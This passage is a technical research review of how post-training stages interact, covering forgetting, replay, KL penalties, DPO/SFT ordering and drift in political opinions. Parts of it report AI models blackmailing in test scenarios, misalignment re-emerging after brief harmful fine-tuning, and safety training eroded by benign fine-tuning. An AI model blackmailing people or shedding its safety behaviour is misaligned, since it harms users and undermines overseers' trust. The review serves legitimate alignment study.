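The kind of document probably matters. OpenAI's documents showed AI systems making the right choice in specific situations and explained why each avoided the alternative, but did not describe the trained model's own character in general. However, Anthropic's stories were also fiction about AI characters, many of them not Claude, and they did work. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents linking compassion for animals to AI assistants had more effect than documents about animal welfare that never mentioned AI. They also found that the model that wrote the documents mattered. With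 the same templates, training on documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 47% on their animal-welfare test, compared with 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Grok 4 Fast, though each figure comes from a single training run.

Examples inside the documents may also account for much of their benefit. For the two charter rules that their fine-tuning never demonstrated, Baines and colleagues replaced documents showing an AI applying the rules with the same amount of text that only described them. The documents' benefit on those rules shrank in both models. This suggests that describing a principle may not be enough, although a lack of examples can't explain OpenAI's result, because its documents were full of them.

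Later safety training looks like the best explanation. OpenAI deliberately left it out, so its model never saw conversations in which the assistant acted on what the documents taught. Li and colleagues' results suggest that documents alone have limited effects and that demonstrations strengthen them. Google DeepMind's early models, which knew their traits but didn't act on them, also fit this explanation. The main evidence against it is that blackmail in Anthropic's experiment fell from 65% to 19% with generic chat data alone. That data may have contained some safety examples, since the generic mixture in the persistence experiment included a small amount of safety data.

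The behavior that reinforcement learning rewards may also matter. Anthropic rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. In the trading-ship experiments, the charter's influence largely disappeared when reinforcement learning without written reasoning replaced SFT. Separating the role of the rewards from that of safety training would require giving several models the same documents and varying the safety demonstrations and the reinforcement learning independently. None of these groups has published that comparison.

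The results also conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI's model trained on alignment documents was less willing to blackmail than either of the other two models in its study, and most of the evidence from Li and colleagues and from Anthropic comes from blackmail and closely related scenarios. Blackmail was the only one of OpenAI's chat tests on which behaviour did not improve during reinforcement learning. Documents about good AI behaviour may therefore help most in dramatic scenarios that resemble stories about AI, and where later training helps little. Broader tests at Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggest that the benefit can extend beyond such scenarios, but both companies also used conversations that demonstrated the desired behaviour.

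In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is hard to reconcile with the hope in *Teaching Claude Why* that fine-tuning on some of a character's traits will bring out the rest once documents have described the whole character.

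Baines and colleagues used an invented programming language, "Python 4", to test whether fine-tuning a model on some of the rules it had learned from documents would also lead it to use the rest. The documents taught eight unusual rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them. In the largest model, use of the other four fell from 75% to 50% during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on four rules clearly did not increase use of the others, although the model often solved the problems by other means, and programming rules are not values.

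## Why later training can erase earlier training

Later training can damage what a model learned earlier, even when the new data doesn't contradict it. In the Python 4 experiment, for example, training a model on some of the invented rules weakened its use of the others. This can happen because a network stores nearly everything it learns in the same weights, and each training step changes those weights using only the data in the current batch.

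### Shared weights and absent data

Let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the loss on the current data and $L_{\text{old}}$ the loss on earlier data. A step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_{\text{new}}$, which changes the old loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

If the new-task and old-task gradients point in similar directions, a training step on the new task also lowers the old task's loss. If they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises, and nothing corrects this because the old loss isn't part of the objective. For example, if a model with two weights has a new-task gradient of (2, 1) and an old-task gradient of (1, −3), their dot product is −1, so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the old loss by about 0.01. Thousands of such steps can ruin the model's performance on the old task.

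In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 million parameters on addition, then on reversing digits, then on sorting them, and finally on addition modulo 1000. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. When the researchers mixed in examples of the earlier tasks, generated by a frozen copy of the model, the model kept all four skills. It therefore had enough capacity for all of them, and it had forgotten the earlier tasks because the later training data didn't include them.

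Later training sometimes erases earlier training because the model lacks room for both. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Marek and colleagues trained one small model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, after which it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with strong protection against forgetting. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without that loss.

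### Losing a skill and no longer showing it

The work on spurious forgetting showed that a model can score lower on a task without losing the skill. Harmon and colleagues list a 2024 study which found that fine-tuning skews how a model infers which task it has been given, but doesn't erase its ability to do the task. In such cases, a different prompt can get the model to use the skill again.

Another way to check whether earlier training has been erased is to measure how fast the model relearns it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to give safe responses, reversed this with unsafe examples, and then repeated the safety training. They began the last stage from checkpoints whose safety scores had fallen to about their original level. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster, so some trace of that stage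 had survived. Emergent misalignment also left a trace. After benign fine-tuning had removed the bad behaviour, a few steps of harmful training brought it back, so a developer who tests only behaviour would miss what remains of earlier training.

### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that alignment is fragile because it uses so little data. They start from the link between prediction and compression. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so a model with a lower next-token loss also compresses text better. They then treat the whole training history as one model of limited size compressing three datasets together: pre-training text, alignment data and some later fine-tuning data. If dataset $i$ has size $n_i$ and distribution $p_i$, the model learns the mixture

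$$p=\frac{n_1p_1+n_2p_2+n_3p_3}{n_1+n_2+n_3}.$$

If a model is trained on a trillion tokens of text and then aligned on a billion, pre-training has 1,000 times the weight. Ji and colleagues prove that when a small amount of later data is added, compression of the alignment data changes $n_1/n_2$ times as fast as compression of the pre-training text, up to a constant factor. Here $n_1/n_2$ is the ratio of pre-training data to alignment data, which is 1,000 in this example. They compare the datasets to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further, and call the property elasticity. From it they predict that pre-trained models will resist alignment (resistance) and that aligned models will return quickly towards pre-trained behaviour under further fine-tuning (rebound).

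To test resistance, researchers saved three checkpoints during one pass of SFT and collected responses from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later responses and later checkpoints on earlier responses. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The loss includes the entropy of the text, so it may have been lower because the earlier checkpoints' responses were more predictable.

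Rebound was tested by fine-tuning models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (safe answers, or cheerful film reviews) and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first but fell faster before levelling off. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pre-training data, and also appeared when the negative examples came first. But unsafe examples would push a model towards unsafe answers regardless of its pre-training data, so these results don't separate the effect of that data from the effect of the fine-tuning examples.

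### How well elasticity holds up

The theorem assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together. In practice, alignment data come late, and an ideal SFT run ends at the demonstrators' distribution regardless of how much text the model trained on before. The result also requires assumptions beyond the mixture formula. If the datasets had no responses in common, adding new data would shrink the probability of every earlier response by the same factor, whichever dataset it came from. To get an unequal effect, the proof assumes that every dataset gives some weight to every response and that these weights follow independent Pareto distributions. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the theory's main limitation.

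The paper is also inconsistent about a sign. It defines its normalised compression rate as a constant minus the ordinary rate, so a rise should mean shorter codes, but it describes a rise as worse compression. As printed, the theorem doesn't establish that later data make the model worse on the alignment data, so the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

Huang, Chen and Dong offer an account of rebound that doesn't depend on data volume. Let $s$ be the probability that the model's response is aligned, $a_i$ the probability of token $i$ given an aligned response, and $b_i$ its probability given a misaligned one. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force during SFT is

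$$F=-s\sum_i a_i^2+(1-s)\sum_i b_i^2.$$

When $s$ is close to 1, the first term dominates and pulls the model away from alignment. When $s$ is close to 0, the second term pulls it back. The force is stronger if the responses are narrow, as measured by $\sum a_i^2$, which is 1 for a model that always refuses with the same token and 0.1 for one that spreads its refusals evenly over ten tokens.

The researchers tested this with four safety datasets, ranging from a single refusal template to responses in many styles. Among models with equal safety scores, those trained on narrower datasets lost their safety faster, even when the later data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Losing safety after unrelated training is better evidence of rebound than losing it after training on unsafe answers. They also found that misaligned models returned to normal about as readily as aligned ones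 lost their alignment. They couldn't measure the forces directly in models of this size, so the experiments test only the theory's qualitative predictions.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested which fine-tuning examples weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 harmless examples chosen from 15,000. The success rate of attacks rose from 2% to 18% with the examples that produced the largest gradients, to 13% with random examples, and to 6% with medium-gradient examples. The large-gradient examples also left the model closer to its pre-trained version, but their gradients pointed only slightly more towards the pre-trained weights, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. Many of these examples were questions with very short answers, which clash with an assistant's wordy style.

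Evidence on scale is mixed. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that larger models better preserved translation into languages missing from the fine-tuning data. That fits elasticity, since a larger model may keep pre-trained skills and lose newer ones. Marek and colleagues found that, at a fixed model size, longer pre-training made models forget more of their pre-training text. This is harder to reconcile with elasticity, which implies that more pre-training data should make a model harder to change. The effects of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents also survived later fine-tuning without any rebound. Small, narrow fine-tuning effects seem easy to reverse, but there is only weak evidence that data volume is the reason.

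### Why SFT tends to forget more than reinforcement learning

In *Retaining by Doing*, first released in October 2025, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen assistants on one task at a time and measured the effect on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. For SFT they used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and for reinforcement learning they used GRPO. In the table, "gain" is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, and "drop" is the average fall on the other tasks, both in percentage points.

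| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
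| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The fairest comparison is Qwen on general knowledge, where both methods gained nearly the same amount, but SFT lost 14.6 points and reinforcement learning lost 0.2. On following instructions, SFT learned more, which may explain part of its larger drop. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, controlled for this by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing the best trade-offs each method could reach. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning still preserved more of what the model had learned earlier.

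Chen and colleagues traced the difference to on-policy data. Removing GRPO's KL penalty had little effect, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimate learned less but also forgot little. SFT on the starting model's own correct answers still caused heavy forgetting, but regenerating the answers before each pass over the data mostly prevented it. So the data can be slightly out of date, which means the remedy takes less compute than full reinforcement learning.

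SFT minimises forward KL, which makes a model cover everything its source produces. The source here is the new data, which contain none of the old behaviour, so forward KL doesn't protect that behaviour. Chen and colleagues simulated the difference between forward and reverse KL, using bell curves to represent old and new skills. When the model had a separate curve for each, forward KL took probability from the old curve, while reverse KL mostly moved the new one into place. When the model had only one curve, forward KL caused slightly less forgetting than reverse KL. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) objects that forward KL was fitted only to the new data in this comparison, while the target for reverse KL included the old behaviour. The simulation therefore can't show that the direction of the KL divergence caused the difference in forgetting. Reinforcement learning also began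 to cause forgetting in the simulation when the new target was far from anything the model already did.

### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs on the new task have moved from those of the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning would then cause less forgetting because it finds a solution close to the starting model.

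Suppose a model gives one correct answer, A, a probability of 0.5, another correct answer, B, 0.1, and wrong answers 0.4. Dropping the wrong answers and rescaling gives A 0.83 and B 0.17. This distribution has the smallest reverse KL from the original model of any that is always correct, $-\ln 0.6\approx0.51$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to this distribution even without a KL penalty. If a demonstrator always writes B, SFT instead trains the model towards always answering B, which is equally accurate but has a much larger reverse KL from the original model, $-\ln 0.1\approx2.30$.

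In a small image classifier, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%. In a direct test on the classifier, SFT on the correct labels closest to the model's existing outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on general knowledge, using its own answers produced a smaller KL divergence than using the larger model's (39 against 48) but a greater loss on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that output KL doesn't fully predict forgetting. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement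 learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind earlier skills, although the model learned the new task more slowly. KL divergence seems to be a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it doesn't fully explain it.

An older explanation is that SFT changes the weights more. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, found much larger changes under SFT in every layer, and suggest that these overwrite what the model had learned from reinforcement learning. Much of the SFT change was unnecessary. Randomly undoing half of the weight changes after training lowered average accuracy from 29.3% to 28.4% for SFT, but from 35.5% to 29.9% for reinforcement learning. These results show that SFT could overwrite a great deal, but not that the size of the change causes the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues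 saw large weight changes without forgetting, and forgetting after small ones.

The gap between the methods also depends on how well researchers tune SFT. When Chen and colleagues tried a learning rate ten times smaller, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy, even after ten passes. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting than people think, and notes that some studies use a fixed training recipe or choose the learning rate based only on the new task. It cites work in which smaller learning rates reduced forgetting while performance on the new task stayed comparable.

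The choice of teacher also affects how much a model forgets. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma model and a Qwen model on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly than the Qwen model, whose original outputs were presumably closer to the teacher's. On one unfamiliar science benchmark, the fine-tuned Qwen model even outscored the models trained with reinforcement learning.

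### Forgetting within reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget what it learned earlier in the same run. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, November 2026), the set of prompts stays fixed, but GRPO learns only from prompts that get both correct and incorrect responses. As the model improves, some prompts stop contributing and others start to. If the model's success rate on a problem then falls so low that it no longer samples a correct response, the model may never recover its ability to solve that problem.

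Much of this does not show up in an average score, so Shen and colleagues record each prompt's best success rate so far. The attained gain is the rise from the initial rate to the best rate, and the unrecovered loss is the fall from the best rate to the current one. Averaged over prompts, the net improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. When Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics, its attained gain was 28.2 points and its unrecovered loss was 17.5.

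To isolate the effect of the changing data, the researchers saved successful responses from GRPO runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled, with the same settings. The original order led to more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and task, and to lower final accuracy in four. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B reached 23.2% accuracy with the original order and 26.0% with the shuffled order. It solved 51.9% of problems at least once in 64 tries with the original order and 59.4% with the shuffled order.

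### Replay

Replay puts old data back into training. The objective becomes

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

so a step that damages the old task now has a cost. The old data may be original text, stored responses or text that the model generates itself. Even a little can help, as the few safety examples in Minder and colleagues' chemistry training did.

Marek and colleagues found that replaying self-generated text worked as well as replaying real pre-training data. They taught Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To produce the replay text, they gave the model only the marker that begins a document and had it generate the rest, which resembled its pre-training data. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on this text almost eliminated forgetting on general-knowledge tests. The same penalty also worked on pre-training data from another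 model, Olmo 3. But ordinary next-token training on the Olmo data caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn an additional distribution.

Replay adds text to generate and process at each step. Without it, the usual way to protect earlier training is to use a low learning rate, which requires many more steps. In one experiment, replay allowed a higher rate, so the model reached its target faster overall.

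Shen and colleagues replayed successful responses during reinforcement learning, favouring problems that the model rarely solved. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without replay, then with it, except in the last column, which is in points.

| Model and task | Final accuracy | Solved in 64 tries | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 34.4 → 41.3 | 68.8 → 75.5 | 17.5 → 4.5 |
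| Qwen2.5-3B, letter-arithmetic puzzles | 31.8 → 58.6 | 31.8 → 59.4 | 0.2 → 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, coding | 60.5 → 59.6 | 69.8 → 77.9 | 9.1 → 6.6 |

With ordinary training, the model stopped improving on the puzzles within about 150 steps, so it had little to forget. Replay kept bringing back solutions that the model no longer produced, which gave it something to learn from. In most cases, however, the model gained less with replay. Qwen3-8B's gain fell from 28.2 to 22.1 points, but the model kept far more of it.

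### KL penalties, mixed objectives and averaged weights

The KL penalty in RLHF discourages changes to the model's responses to the new prompts. It protects behaviour on other prompts only indirectly, which may be why removing it made so little difference in Chen and colleagues' experiments. It also holds the model near its starting point, so it can't protect anything the model has learned since. Shen and colleagues found that on mathematics the penalty reduced both learning and forgetting, and left more of the loss unrecovered than replay did. The penalty did better on coding, where the base model could already solve most of the problems within 64 tries.

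A developer can also keep the earlier stage's objective alongside the new one, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they added pre-training text to InstructGPT's RLHF. This is replay with the original loss, and it requires suitable data. Marek and colleagues' result with the Olmo text suggests that a developer without the original corpus should penalise changes in the model's predictions instead.

Weight averaging works after training. If $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the weights before and after a stage, the developer uses

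$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Suppose that the old loss grows with the square of the distance from $\theta_0$, and the new loss with the square of the distance from $\theta_1$. The midpoint then has only a quarter of the damage to the old task and keeps three quarters of the improvement on the new one. Real losses needn't have this shape. Harmon and colleagues list a 2024 study in which averaging reduced the forgetting caused by RLHF. It needs no old data and no further training, but the developer has to test several values of $\alpha$ and usually gives up some of the new skill.

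Yuan and colleagues instead protect individual weights. They alternate reinforcement learning with SFT, and during SFT they freeze the weights that reinforcement learning changed most. They also limit SFT to problems the model usually fails and to the tokens where its predictions are most uncertain. The combined method gave better reasoning scores than the previous best method while using 1.5% as much SFT data and 20.4% as much reinforcement learning data.

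## What changes when the stages are reordered

In the ideal case, reward stages such as RLHF and DPO can come in any order without changing the result, provided each uses the previous model as its reference, but an SFT stage overwrites the effects of earlier stages on the prompts it covers. Some experiments with real models follow this pattern quite closely. Others depart from it, usually because the same weights are used for many prompts or because the model never samples some responses.

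### DPO and SFT, in turn or together

A developer who fine-tunes an already aligned model on new demonstrations is running preference training first and SFT second. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied what the model loses this way. They judge it by a weighted sum of the two losses,

$$L_\lambda(\theta)=\lambda L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta),$$

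and ask how far the final model lies above the lowest value that any setting of the weights could reach.

A made-up example with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how training on one loss and then the other can miss a solution where both are zero. Suppose the preference loss is zero whenever $a+b=3$, the SFT loss is zero whenever $a=1$, and each run takes the shortest route to zero loss. Both losses are zero at $(a, b) = (1, 2)$. Starting from (0, 0), preference training stops at (1.5, 1.5) and SFT then moves the model to (1, 1.5), where the sum is only 2.5. In the other order, the model goes to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1), where $a$ is too large. In both orders, only the loss trained last ends at zero. Switching back and forth between the two losses brings the model closer to (1, 2) every round.

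Fernando and colleagues prove that for some datasets the sequential result stays a fixed amount above the best value, however long the two stages run. They also prove that randomly alternating between the two losses approaches the best value, with a gap that shrinks roughly as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Both proofs treat the model as a set of fixed, bounded features with trainable weights on top, which is accurate if the developer trains only the last layer but does not cover training a whole network. Under this assumption both losses are convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the sequential shortfall must come from the schedule.

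The theorem also shows only that bad datasets exist. Its proof uses a model with a single weight, trained on one preference pair and one SFT example. Decreasing the weight lowers the preference loss but raises the SFT loss, so no setting satisfies both, unlike in the two-weight example. When both losses count equally, the best compromise is a weight of −5, but an SFT stage as long as the preference stage pushes the weight back to 0 or above. The two training examples have different prompts, so they interfere only because they share a weight, and the ideal case ignores this sharing.

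The team then trained Llama 3 8B on human preference data and on instruction data written by GPT-4. The table gives results with the two losses weighted equally. GPT-4 Turbo judged how often each model's responses beat the reference responses in the preference data.

| Method | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 72.8% | 65.6% |
| Both losses at every step | 73.4% | 84.2% |
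| Random alternation | 72.7% | 85.8% |
| Alternation that favours the loss further from its best value | 73.4% | 86.1% |

Joint training did clearly better on the second measure and made almost no difference on the first. DPO came last in the sequential run, so forgetting the preferences can't explain that run's lower win rate. The judge may have favored the style of the GPT-4 answers, and the DPO stage may have weakened that style.

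Computing both losses at every step lengthened training by up to 58%, while alternating between them added very little. The adaptive version requires the best achievable value of each loss, which takes separate training runs to find. All the joint methods also need both datasets at once, and a developer who downloads an aligned model often doesn't have its preference data.

### Which stage sets a model's opinions

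In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models through SFT and then preference training. They prepared 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from prompts by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o.

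SFT changed these averages quickly. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and neared its peak within the first 9% of the steps. On Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, neutrality barely changed and support rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the datasets. Among examples related to the test questions, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive, although people use both datasets to teach instruction following, not opinions.

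The team then trained the models further with PPO, DPO or SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model) on two popular preference datasets. They describe the resulting changes as minimal. That description fits DPO, which moved no stance by more than 0.13 in their tabulated comparison, but it fits PPO and SimPO less well. PPO raised support on climate change by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, both more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration.

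They attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style. An ideal reward stage would also make small changes here, because it would not alter anything the raters are indifferent to. To test this explanation, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive response was preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO did not raise it. When the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance.

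Preference training can change opinions when the data contrast them, but the effect depends heavily on the algorithm. In theory, PPO and DPO have the same optimum if they use the same $\beta$ and the reward model is accurate. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the lack of change under PPO to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. For DPO they report the reverse, with a larger $\beta$ allowing more drift. In an ideal run, a larger $\beta$ would hold the model closer to its reference. A run that stops early could behave as they report, because $\beta$ also scales DPO's gradient.

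SFT came first in all these experiments, so they can't separate the effect of SFT from that of being the first stage, when a base model has no settled way of answering.

### Eleven opinion mixtures, five paths

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also always started with SFT in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, but they varied what came next and the balance of opinions in the data. They used US survey questions whose most common answer differed between two groups. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They trained on half the questions, each in 25 rewordings, and used the other half to test whether the preference spread to new questions.

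For each pair, they made eleven versions of the training data, with one group's answers making up 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. In DPO, the percentage is the share of pairs in which that group's answer is the preferred one. In GRPO, it is the chance that the reward goes to that group's answer each time a prompt comes up. They then trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using five sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, SFT then DPO then GRPO, and SFT then GRPO then DPO.

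The main measure is the agreement score,

$$\mathrm{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the questions on which the model's most probable answer matches the first or the second group's. A score of 0.5 means equal agreement with both.

In the first experiment, every stage before the last used balanced data. On questions covered in training, the models usually exaggerated the imbalance in the last stage's data. Part of this exaggeration comes from scoring only the most probable answer. An ideal SFT model trained on 60% Democratic answers gives the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question, so its most probable answer is always Democratic and its score is 1. When the researchers scored the full probabilities instead, the exaggeration shrank, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. On new questions, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. When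 they reasoned in writing before answering, their scores roughly matched the mixture.

The exaggeration was stronger with DPO last than with GRPO last in eight of the nine combinations of model and group pair. When DPO came last, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the party questions was 17.3 points further from 0.5 than the mixture was. When GRPO came last, it was only 0.2 points further.

Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model too confident for GRPO to learn from. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to one of two answers. The sampling temperature used here makes likely answers even more likely, so only about 1% of groups of eight would contain the other answer, and the rest would give GRPO almost no signal. DPO avoids this problem because it learns from fixed pairs. If this explanation is right, the order matters here because of limited sampling.

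### Removing a preference that is already there

In the second experiment, the model first learned a preference, and later training was meant to remove it. The table shows the two extreme cases for Llama 3.1 8B, in which every stage before the last used only one party's answers. "Neutral" means a score between 0.4 and 0.6, and the percentages are the share of Democratic answers in the last stage.

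| Last stage | Earlier stages all Republican | Earlier stages all Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| Second SFT | Neutral at 50%, Democratic from 60% | Neutral at 50%, Republican up to 40% |
| DPO after SFT | Republican up to 60%, neutral at 70%, Democratic from 80% | Democratic from 40%, Republican up to 30% |
| GRPO after SFT | Republican at every share | Democratic from 30%, neutral up to 20% |
| GRPO after SFT and DPO | Republican at every share | Democratic at every share |
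| DPO after SFT and GRPO | Republican up to 60%, mixed results above | Mostly Democratic, neutral at 0% and 30% |

In all three models, a second SFT stage on roughly balanced data removed the preference, however strong it was. DPO on balanced data left most of it in place. Paths with both DPO and GRPO kept the most, though the effect of their order depended on the model. With GRPO last, 4 of the 11 Llama starting points, 5 of the Qwen ones and 8 of the OLMo ones could not reach equal agreement under any mixture. With DPO last, the counts were 3, 7 and 0.

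The SFT and DPO results are close to what the ideal formulas predict. SFT ends at the mixture in its data, so 50% gives a neutral model from any start. For DPO, a share $p$ of pairs favouring the Democratic answer corresponds to a reward lead of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which multiplies the previous model's odds of that answer by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When the pairs are split 50/50, this factor is 1, so training on them changes nothing. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 used here, the factor is about 58 at 60% and about 4,800 at 70%. A stronger starting preference therefore needs more opposing pairs to cancel it, as the researchers found. The starting preference persists under DPO because the previous model is the reference, even if all of DPO's assumptions hold.

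The ideal case does not hold for GRPO. These runs had no KL penalty, so the best policy always gives the majority answer, regardless of the starting model. Yet the all-Republican model stayed Republican even when only Democratic answers earned a reward, probably because it almost never sampled a Democratic answer after three passes over only Republican ones.

The learning rate for SFT was 40 times that for DPO and GRPO, so some of SFT's ability to overwrite may come from larger steps. Step size can't fully explain the DPO results, though, because DPO did reverse the preference when enough pairs opposed it. A more serious problem is that the models had apparently learned partly which option number to pick. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too. The scores may therefore be weaker evidence about values than they appear.

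### Equal scores, different histories

Models with about the same agreement score can differ in confidence. With balanced data throughout, all five training paths ended with agreement scores near 0.5 in most cases. But on a confidence scale from 0 to 1, the models scored below 0.25 after SFT alone and above 0.9 after SFT, DPO and GRPO.

Liu and colleagues also tried five ways of pushing 297 Llama models towards the opposite party's answers. In the first, they told the model in the prompt that other people, such as researchers, gave the opposing answer. In the second, they told it to ignore the question and output the number of the opposing option. In the other three, they added a steering vector to the model's internal activations, undid half of the weight change from the last stage, or fine-tuned the model on 40 opposing examples taken from other questions. The table shows the percentage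 of Democratic answers that flipped in two-stage models that ended with a Democratic preference.

| Preference after the first stage | Others' answer | Override | Steering | Half of last stage undone | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 26 |
| Neutral | 9 | 39 | 30 | 13 | 29 |
| Republican | 1 | 2 | 5 | 59 | 37 |

Models that were neutral after the first stage were the easiest to sway with prompts. Models that had reversed their preference resisted prompts well but were the easiest to change through their weights. The 59% partly reflects the test's design, because undoing half of the stage that created a preference should weaken that preference. This explanation doesn't apply to the fine-tuning result, which was stronger in the other two models. Across all paths, fine-tuning on 40 examples flipped 20% of answers in Qwen models that had kept a clear first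 preference and 55% in those that had lost or reversed it. The figures for OLMo were 26% and 64%. The effect of steering varied between models, so the pattern in the steering column may not be general.

The ideal formulas describe a model only by its probabilities for each prompt, so two training histories that lead to the same probabilities are equivalent. Real models also keep traces of their history in the weights, which affect how they respond to altered prompts and to later training. This is consistent with the faster relearning that Huang, Chen and Dong saw in models with longer safety training. A preference acquired late can therefore look the same in a test as one acquired early, yet be easier to remove.

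### Two preference stages in either order

The ideal rule applies most directly to two DPO stages in a row. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with four pairs of preferences, each in both orders, resetting the reference model before the second stage. It measured the share of test pairs on which the trained model favored the preferred response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no change.

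| Preference (dataset) | Trained first, after its own stage | Trained first, at the end | Trained second, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 67.0 | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 66.1 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 86.1 | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer2) | 66.0 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 67.3 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
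| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 85.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 82.4 | 84.1 | 86.0 |

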